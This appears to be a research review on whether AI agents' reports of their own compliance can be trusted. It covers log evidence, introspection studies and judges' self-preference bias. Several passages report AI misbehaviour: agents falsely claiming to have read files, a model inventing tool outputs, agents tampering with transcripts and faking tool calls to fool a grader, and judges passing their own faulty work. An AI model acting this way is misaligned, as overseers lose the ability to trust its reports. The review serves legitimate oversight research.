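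Suppose an agent reads every file in half of its reviews. Its report mentions a specific detail from each file after 80% of the complete reviews and 10% of the incomplete ones. A report with those details raises the chance that the review was complete from 50% to 89%, and a report without them lowers it to 18%. A reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether the review was complete, and checking for the details removes 0.40 bits of it on average. That makes the details useful evidence, though no method of interpreting their presence or absence can remove more than that average.

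Shin reaches zero by applying the inequality to a different quantity, the residual

B − E[B | Y]

The residual is what remains of the behaviour after subtracting the best prediction that can be made from the text. The proof then assumes that the residual is independent of the text, which is a very strong assumption when compliance is yes or no, scored as 1 or 0. In the example, the residual is 0.11 or −0.89 when the report has the details and 0.82 or −0.18 when it doesn't, so it depends on the text. For yes-or-no compliance, the residual can be independent of the text only if the text settles whether the model complied or gives no information about it. Except where the text settles the question, the proof therefore assumes its conclusion.

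The paper's experiments don't establish the conclusion either. Nine volunteers read the text from 29 sessions and sorted them into three categories. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would probably have got a few of those right, so the volunteers may have been reluctant to believe that any session had complied. Language models that read the same texts averaged between 40% and 53% correct, and the best got 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing. With 29 sessions, the lower figures could be luck, but 60% would be unlikely if the text contained no information.

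If agents write the same sentence whether they did the work or skipped it, readers cannot use that sentence to tell which happened. OverclaimBench suggests that claims of completeness are nearly as uninformative as that. Admissions of skipped work are more useful, since an agent that reports leaving 113 proofs unread tells the reader about the gap in the report itself.

### What a log leaves out

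The most obvious objection is that an agent can open a file without reading it. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent opened every file, it read fewer than half of the lines. Counting lines instead of files would be stricter, but a model can also receive text without paying proper attention to it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. A log would show that the whole proof had reached the model, yet in some runs the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, when the faulty one had none.

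This weakness would get worse if developers rewarded agents for opening files. An agent could pass by printing one line from each of 519 documents. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that an agent trained against their own imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

Logs don't show whether a false claim was intentional. An agent that claims to have read 240 proofs after opening one may be lying or may have lost track of its work. OverclaimBench deliberately leaves this question out and measures only whether the claim is false. That is enough for a user deciding whether to trust a review, but a developer trying to fix the agent also needs to know the cause, because confusion and deception call for different training.

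Records can also be incomplete. Yang's team started with 395 disputed claims and had to leave 56 unclassified because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time. Work by subagents is easy to miss, and Smyth's team had to collect the subagents' separate session records before measuring what an agent had read. A customer of the travel company usually has no access to a log.

The record is trustworthy only if the agent can't write to it. In one AgentDecept run, a model invented tool outputs and return numbers inside its own response, but the software's separate record exposed the invention by showing login errors and no successful returns. However, Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts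 and experimented with tampering. METR found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Anyone relying on logs therefore needs to make sure that the software keeps them out of the agent's reach.

Finally, a model can follow many instructions without doing anything that a log would record. The travel company's model doesn't call a tool to write in English or to be tactful, so a log doesn't show whether it followed those rules, though a program or a judge may be able to tell from the reply. Some instructions about method are even harder to check. If the company tells the model to compare two routes before recommending one, and both are already in the conversation, the model doesn't need to call a tool. The log will be the same whether it compared them or not.

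## Does a model know whether it complied?

If the travel company's model reports that it compared two routes before recommending one, the company can't confirm this from a log and has only the report to rely on. The report is useful only if the model has accurate information about what it did or can get it.

A model's report on its own compliance could fall short in three ways, each of which needs a different kind of experiment to test. The model may contain no trace of whether its reply complied. It may contain a trace that it can't use when it writes the report. Or the report may describe how AI assistants usually behave, in which case it could often be right without containing any information about this model in particular.

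### Confidence in one finished reply

In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that code can check. After each response, they measured how confident the model was that it had followed the instructions.

One measure was verbalized confidence, a number from 0 to 9 that the model writes. Another was p(true), which the model doesn't write. The researchers end a prompt with a choice between "(A) Follow instructions" and "(B) Not follow instructions", and read off the probability that the model assigns to "A" as its next word. Since some probability goes to words that are neither answer, a normalised version divides by the total for both:

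p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If a model assigns a probability of 30% to A, 10% to B and 60% to everything else, p(true) is 0.3 and the normalised version is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses the same ratio to measure a model's confidence in factual answers, but first adds together the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", so that a preference for one spelling doesn't distort the result.

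Neither measure did much better than guessing on IFEval. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, and normalized p(true) between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The models followed the instructions 54% to 64% of the time, so there were plenty of failures to detect.

Part of the trouble was that the models seemed to confuse following the instruction with doing the task well. GPT-4 rated the quality of each response, and the table shows the average confidence of LLaMA-2 7B:

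| | High-quality response | Lower-quality response |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the instruction | 7.42 | 6.64 |

The model was more confident in good responses that broke the instruction than in weaker ones that obeyed it. The paper lists a spread of 0.3 to 0.6 points around each average, so that gap could be noise. But in this table, quality changed confidence by at least 0.53 points and compliance changed it by at most 0.36. A model like this might be quite confident in an excellent French reply to a customer, even though the company wanted the reply in English.

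To remove such confusions, Heo and colleagues built tests from high-quality responses only. In the controlled tests, GPT-4 wrote responses of similar length that were correct, plainly wrong or slightly wrong. In one example, the task is to write a refinery operator's résumé containing the keywords "friends" and "Hanson". The plainly wrong version contains neither word, and the slightly wrong one has only "Hanson". A "realistic" test used responses that several models had produced naturally, without matching their lengths.

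The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations. These are the AUROC ranges across the four models:

| Test | Verbalized confidence | Normalised p(true) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or plainly wrong | 0.64–0.71 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Correct or slightly wrong | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Realistic | 0.48–0.53 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.61–0.72 |

Once quality and length no longer misled them, the models could recognise obvious failures to some extent but could barely recognise slight ones. A company is also most likely to miss slight failures.

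The probes' better results suggest that the activations contain information missing from the models' answers. However, only the probes were trained on labelled successes and failures. On the realistic test, a measure that mostly reflected response length scored 0.61 to 0.63, so the probes may have been partly detecting length. Length can't explain their results on the plainly wrong responses, which matched the correct ones in length.

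These newer tests also measured something different, because the four models were grading controlled responses written by GPT-4 instead of their own. Only the IFEval results measure a model's confidence in its own finished responses, and those results were close to chance.

That may not be true of current models. After training, OpenAI's confessions were almost perfectly accurate about word counts, and Gemma 4 31B could nearly always recognise that a French reply had broken an English-only rule. Neither result shows how well an ordinary current model judges compliance across many kinds of constraint, with a balanced mix of successes and failures.

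### A signal that comes before the reply

In a companion paper, *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the probes detect. They combined five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. They trained a probe on 70 of the tasks and tested it on the other 30.

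The probe predicted compliance on the new tasks from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model. Activations at the end of the response were no more informative.

When the team instead left one type of instruction out of the training data and tested the probe on that type, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.56. Training on 25 types didn't help. The travel company could therefore train a probe for its word limit, but that probe would do little better than guessing on the rule about quoting refund policy.

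The contrast may also mean that the 0.74 to 0.88 is less impressive than it looks. Models follow some types of instruction more often than others, and one model always used a keyword the required number of times. A probe could therefore score above chance on new tasks just by recognising the type of instruction, without detecting anything about the particular response. It would lose that advantage on a type it had never seen.

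The signal seems to have some effect on behaviour. Shifting activations along the probe's direction raised success rates by two to six percentage points, while shifting them in random directions lowered the rates. When the researchers varied the prompts, they found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was worded than to how hard the instruction was or how familiar the task was.

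So the probe works like a forecast. It detects that a certain prompt tends to lead to failure, much as the probe on Llama 3.1 8B could predict whether the model would follow the system's instruction or the user's. A company could use this to reword a prompt before sending it. But the probe doesn't detect what the finished reply contains, so a model that reported this signal would only be reporting how likely it was to comply.

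### Describing general habits

Companies could do much less testing if they could rely on a model's own description of whether it usually keeps to word limits or admits its mistakes. Several studies from 2026 compare such descriptions with behaviour, and most find that the two match poorly.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations and twelve model versions from six companies. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The model has to predict those rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates measures whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it abandons correct answers more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, so its predictions gave no information about how the subjects differ.

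The researchers then gave the models more information, and compared questions about the model itself with the same questions about somebody else. These are average correlations across the nine evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
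| Model asked about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models asked about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but a model's answers about itself predicted its own behaviour little better than that of other models, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.25. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questions, so random variation doesn't explain the result. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing a generic AI assistant, probably one they had learned about from text.

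A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike, and on some of the nine evaluations they nearly did. The two evaluations of whether agents violate a policy are a fairer test because models differ greatly on them, and they are also the closest to the travel company's concern. When given the opening of each task, models predicted their own behavior better if asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than if asked about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). This difference may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

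Asking about "you" had one consistent effect. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates models gave for themselves averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. A company that has to rely on a model's own report would do better to ask it what a typical assistant would do.

Larger models weren't detectably better at describing themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of that behaviour but also changed how they behaved. A model could then accurately describe how it behaved before the training.

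### Consistent answers that don't match behaviour

Questionnaires designed for people might measure the wrong traits for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, including verbosity and "guardedness", which is roughly how cautious a model is.

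The models' self-reported trait scores hardly changed between runs. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five traits, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with those scores. The ratings were imperfect, but good enough to have allowed correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. The human ratings also had an average correlation of 0.51 with ratings by LLM judges, so the models differed in ways that observers could see.

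Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings, though the self-reports barely predicted how many words a model wrote. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious than average.

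With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The low average is more certain, and it shows why a consistent self-report isn't necessarily a good one.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did in everyday tasks, such as limiting a child's use of a tablet. The study ran 18 models on 86 tasks, and an LLM judge classified each run on 23 aspects of behaviour. Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each aspect and were told to report what they usually do rather than what an ideal assistant would do.

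| Behaviour | Chosen in self-reports | Observed in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly admits a mistake when correcting it | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Explains that requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Applies earlier requirements in some later outputs but not others | 67.9% | 27.4% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. A model that admits mistakes 60% of the time should always choose "admits mistakes" when asked for its usual behaviour, so its self-reports would show 100%. But this difference doesn't explain the gap in the top row, because explicit admission was the most common behaviour for only one of the 14 models.

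In the bottom two rows, most answers said that the assistant applies requirements inconsistently. That is a serious fault, and it was less common than the models reported, so self-flattery alone doesn't seem to explain their answers. The models may have been repeating a familiar complaint about chatbots, which would be more consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's generic assistant.

Overall, a model's self-report matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the 23 aspects, compared with 33.3% for random choices. It matched other models' most common behaviour 48.7% of the time, so most of the correct answers weren't specific to the model. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 5, whose reports matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of aspects and other models' on 31.8%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra, at 69.6% and 51.8%. With 14 models and 23 questions, some gaps will arise by chance, but Song and colleagues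 provide a reason to repeat the test on the newest models before assuming all self-descriptions are generic.

### Following a rule without being able to state it

Some of a model's rules come from training, not the conversation. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training never stated the rule. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, and another was rewarded for leaving them out.

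Before training, the model left out all five banned ingredients for 4% of dishes. After training, either on the edited recipes or with the reward, it left out all five for about 90%. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named fewer of the banned ones than before training. The average fell from 0.48 out of five to 0.16 with the edited recipes and 0.07 with the reward.

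The 0.48 is an odd baseline because the untrained model had no such rule to report. The low scores after training are more informative, since the model now had a rule but almost never stated it. It had apparently learned to suppress certain words in any context. When asked what a professional chef would use, the original model mentioned at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes, but the version trained with a reward did so for only 14%. A model that avoids writing "garlic" will have trouble reporting that it avoids garlic. Adding 20 examples in which the model stated its rule did not change the score.

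Self-reports seem to do better in another test. When the model was asked which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, its answers correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, and a guess based only on how often each ingredient appears was right 77.4% of the time. Agarwal concludes that the model can answer direct questions about the ingredients but cannot list its constraints.

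But garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in this test, which is hard to reconcile with a model that omits all five ingredients nine times in ten. The 87.8% may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can report a learned rule. The experiment also covers only one small model and one artificial rule. The travel company's model has an easier task because it can reread the system message before reporting on its word limit.

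### Evidence that models know something others don't

The most influential evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They asked a model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply without first writing out its reasoning.

Untrained models predicted their own behaviour badly, so the researchers trained each one on records of its past behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same records. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. If only the records mattered, the two should have done about equally well. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. Giving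 GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%.

In a further experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on more data, none of which asked the model about itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised a description of itself.

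Privileged access usually means that a model knows something about itself that an equally informed outsider doesn't. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the method failed on long answers, where models predicted the length of their responses or the name of a story's main character no better than by guessing the most common answer. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way to a user's objection. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

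Another explanation is that models predict similar models well, and each model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this argument and accepts that models predict themselves best, because they have access to their own learned concepts. It adds that such results don't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says introspection requires both privileged access and a second computation that monitors the first. In one experiment it discusses, models learned to make choices using random weights, such as the relative importance of an option's features, and could then report those weights. They couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense or inferred them from their choices, which they made in separate conversations. But training might have stored the weights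 as a fact about the model, much as a person can know their blood type without looking inward.

A travel company wouldn't care which of these explanations is right if the reports were accurate. It would care whether they are better than what another model could tell it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something close to that. A model makes a decision, such as whether a patient probably has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

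(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger.

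This is better evidence for practical self-knowledge than predicting the second letter of an answer, because it involves recent models and the kind of reasons someone might want to know. Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that used them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

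Other attempts to find privileged access have failed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other's changes as well as its own. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether text was generated at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models judging their own text did no better than chance or than other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, and notes that people also give confident but false reasons for their choices.

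### What each study asked the model to report

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by the question they put to the model:

| Subject of the report | Question the travel company might ask | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| General habits | Do you usually keep to word limits? | Blandfort and Pawar; Contreras; Song and colleagues |
| A rule learned in training | Which topics do you avoid? | Agarwal |
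| An answer not yet written | Would you reply to this customer in English? | Binder and colleagues |
| Reasons for one decision | Why did you recommend this route? | Mayne and colleagues |
| Compliance of one finished reply | Was that reply under 100 words? | Heo and colleagues |

A model might be bad at describing its habits but good at checking a reply, just as someone who doesn't know how often they misspell words can still proofread a letter. Describing a habit requires information about many past conversations, which the model usually can't see, while checking a reply only requires rereading it and the instruction. The low correlations for habits are therefore weak evidence against self-reports like OpenAI's confessions.

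For the same reason, a model can check a reply successfully without self-knowledge. Any model can count the words, for example. Privileged access could help only where the text doesn't show whether the model complied, such as whether it compared the two routes.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests whether a current model judges its own compliance better than an equally informed outsider does, across many kinds of instruction. An experiment could test this by having two models, A and B, each write several replies to the same prompts. For each prompt, the researchers would keep one reply that broke an instruction and one that followed it, matched for length and quality. Knowing that an instruction is hard would then not help distinguish the two replies.

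Both models would judge both sets of replies, with access to the same conversation and any written reasoning. Any training in judging would have to be equal, and the test should use types of instruction that were absent from that training. Judging both sets matters because A may simply be the better judge. If "A on B" is A's AUROC when judging B's replies, the advantage of judging one's own work is

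½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

Suppose A scores 0.80 on its own replies and B scores 0.72 on them. A's lead could come from self-knowledge or from being better at judging replies in general. If A also beats B on B's replies, by 0.78 to 0.70, the self-knowledge advantage is ½ × (0.08 − 0.08), or zero. If A scored 0.66 on B's replies instead, the advantage would be ½ × (0.08 + 0.04), or 0.06. Testing a third model from A's family would show whether similarity to A could produce the same advantage.

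The most informative instructions would be ones whose fulfilment doesn't show in the reply, such as an instruction to compare two routes. Researchers could rerun the conversation many times, varying the price and duration of each route. If changes to one route never affect the recommendation, the model isn't really comparing them, whatever it reports. This method shows how the model generally behaves on a prompt, not what it did in a single run, so it would need prompts on which the model almost always does the same thing.

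Researchers could test whether a model's reports of compliance depend on information inside the model. They would train a probe to detect compliance from the model's internal activity, check that it works on new types of instruction, and then alter the signal it detects while leaving the reply unchanged. If the report changed from "complied" to "did not comply" and the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, the signal would be affecting the report. If the probe worked but altering the signal never changed the report, the model would contain information about its compliance that didn't affect its report.

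## Do models judge their own work more leniently?

A model could contain good information about whether it complied and still overrate its compliance. Suppose the travel company has its model grade replies against the company's instructions, and the model passes 95% of its own replies but only 85% of those from other models. It may grade its own replies more leniently, or its replies may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that comparing raw scores conflates the two.

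Counting only replies that break an instruction can remove most of the difference in quality between the model's own replies and those of other models. A model that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures may be just as lenient with everyone else's. Equal leniency inflates all the scores but still leaves the models ranked in the right order. If the judge favours itself, it can rank the wrong model first, and its record on other models' replies will make its self-reports look more reliable than they are.

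### Dividing one error rate by another

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in April, separate favouritism from general leniency with a ratio:

share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means that the judge doesn't favour itself. Other models from the judge's family don't count as unrelated, because the judge might favour them too. Here are three invented judges:

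| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| C | 4% | 1% | 4 |

Judge B is the worst of the three but has no bias towards itself. Judge C has the highest ratio and makes the fewest mistakes, so a high ratio alone is no reason to reject a judge. The ratio also has a ceiling. Judge B passes 60% of other models' failures, so its ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

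Favouritism makes a judge's verdict on its own work less informative. Suppose judge A passes 90% of compliant replies whoever wrote them, but also passes 20% of an unrelated model's non-compliant replies and 30% of its own. Its verdict of "complied" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, for the unrelated model's reply and 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, for its own.

### Favouritism on objective criteria

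Pombal's team had 12 models respond to IFEval's prompts and then grade all the responses, one constraint at a time. IFEval's code supplied the correct verdicts. The judges were 81% to 91% accurate, but always answering "satisfied" would have scored about 90%. The error rates on broken constraints are more revealing:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | 95% interval |
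|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 | 0.48 to 2.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.1% | 18.5% | 1.30 | 0.81 to 1.85 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 | 1.11 to 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 | 0.64 to 1.32 |

Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only those for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. The 11 results aren't independent, because the judges graded the same responses. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a wide interval because the model broke only 32 constraints. It wrongly passed seven of them, about two more than it would have at its error rate for unrelated models.

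The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where the judges had to decide whether a program would pass each of a series of tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failures, or 38%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Qwen3 235B was slightly harsher on itself than on others. The interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats each failed test as separate evidence, even though one faulty program can fail many tests at once.

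These results show that objective criteria don't prevent favouritism, but not that GPT-5 is 20 times as likely to overlook a broken instruction in its own replies. To predict whether a program passes a test, a judge has to work out what the program does. A model that misunderstood the problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when grading. It has much less opportunity to repeat a misunderstanding when checking a reply for commas. The IFEval results are the relevant ones for instruction following, and they suggest a small bias that the study was mostly too small to measure.

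To include criteria that code can't check, Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by people. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave itself a relative bonus of four to five points out of 100. The two Llama models were harsher on themselves than on others. Favouritism was no stronger on criteria about following instructions than on those about accuracy. The researchers had no certain answers to compare with, so they used the majority vote of five judges, and GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the majority about its own response.

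### Are a strong model's failures just harder to spot?

GPT-5 solves most programming problems, so the ones it fails tend to be difficult, and any judge might miss its errors on them. Pombal's team checked this by counting only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 in the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 in the comparison with Qwen3 235B. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

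Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, apply a similar control to four earlier studies and find that little of the reported bias remains. Those studies asked a judge to choose between its own inferior answer and a better one from another model. On maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answer a 54% chance of being the better one. When the researchers replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, the figure was 34%, so only the remaining 20 points could be favouritism. Llama 3.1 8B rated other models' wrong answers slightly higher than its own, at about 38% compared with 33%.

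This control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about 79% on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The study used older models and had them choose between two answers, which Pombal and colleagues found produces more favouritism than grading against a checklist. The 89.6% doesn't apply to Pombal's ratio, which already compares how a judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. The result is a good reason to distrust studies that make no such comparison.

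Another method compares how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, with gaps ranging from 0.3 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

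The study also shows how general strictness can hide favouritism. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also tended to rank it first. However, Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions. The 1.22 places aren't necessarily errors, because a model might rank its own answers highly based on a consistent and reasonable view of what a good answer contains.

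### Panels of judges and longer reasoning

Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's favouritism. Pombal and colleagues used five judges from different model families. On GPT-5's programs, the ratio fell from about 20 to 4.2. On IFEval, it fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but there were so few failures that the drop could easily be due to chance.

Voting works best when judges make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

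k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others.

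Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. By Kohli's formula, five judges from the same family would count as 1.6 independent judges, and five from different families as 2.1. A company could also remove a judge's favouritism directly by excluding that judge, and other models from its family, from any vote on its own replies.

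Making a judge reason for longer doesn't seem to make it fairer. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to about 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every setting. Accuracy and the ratio can rise together if reasoning removes a larger share of the judge's errors on other models' work than of its errors on its own.

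That may explain why an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers to correct ones. They did not compare this with how often judges preferred other models' wrong answers, so the same drop would appear if reasoning simply made the judges better at judging. When Roytburg and colleagues added that comparison, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

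### The same work in a different part of the conversation

In all these studies, the judge sees a response as material to be graded. A self-report usually comes later in the conversation where the model did the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, published in March, tested whether this makes a difference. They asked models to rate the same action in three formats:

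| Format | Where the action appears |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | In a user's message, in a new conversation |
| Same turn | In the response that also contains the rating |
| Next turn | In the model's previous message, followed by a request to rate it |

In the main experiment on correctness, GPT-5 wrote code to fix real software problems and rated each fix, and the project's tests showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated the fixes in a fresh context, its ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated a fix in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. For every 100 pairs of one working and one faulty fix, GPT-5 misranked about one pair in a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and eight in the next.

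The AUROC fell because ratings rose mainly for faulty fixes. Khullar and colleagues found similar shifts when models rated the risk of an action. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated an action 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the same action appeared as its own. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

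Telling a model who wrote the code changed its ratings little. When the code appeared in a fresh context, the average ratings for "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" and no label were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ansari and colleagues likewise found that revealing the authors' names slightly reduced favouritism, from 1.24 places to 1.15. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels did shift judges' scores.

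Developers can miss the bias because they usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. They can present these examples in the conversation as the judge's own work, but the bias is then often weak or absent. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the fixes as Claude's own. On a fixed set of essays, seven of ten models were harsher on an essay when it was presented as their own.

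Suppose the travel company holds back any reply that its model rates below 7. In testing, the model rates another system's faulty replies 4 on average, so the threshold seems safe. In use, it rates its own faulty replies 7 on average, and many of them reach customers. To find this out beforehand, the company would have to run a test in which the model writes the replies and then rates them in the same conversation.

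The experiments used short tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, and none measured compliance with ordinary instructions. But Khullar's team found the bias in the same format as a question at the end of a conversation about whether the model complied. OpenAI's confessions also use this format, although training rewards the model for confessing honestly.

### Why a model might go easy on itself

Models may recognise their own text and favour it. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges whether they had written each response. On code, the judges' combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval, the figures were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish. Recognition may depend on only a few words. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising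 their own answers.

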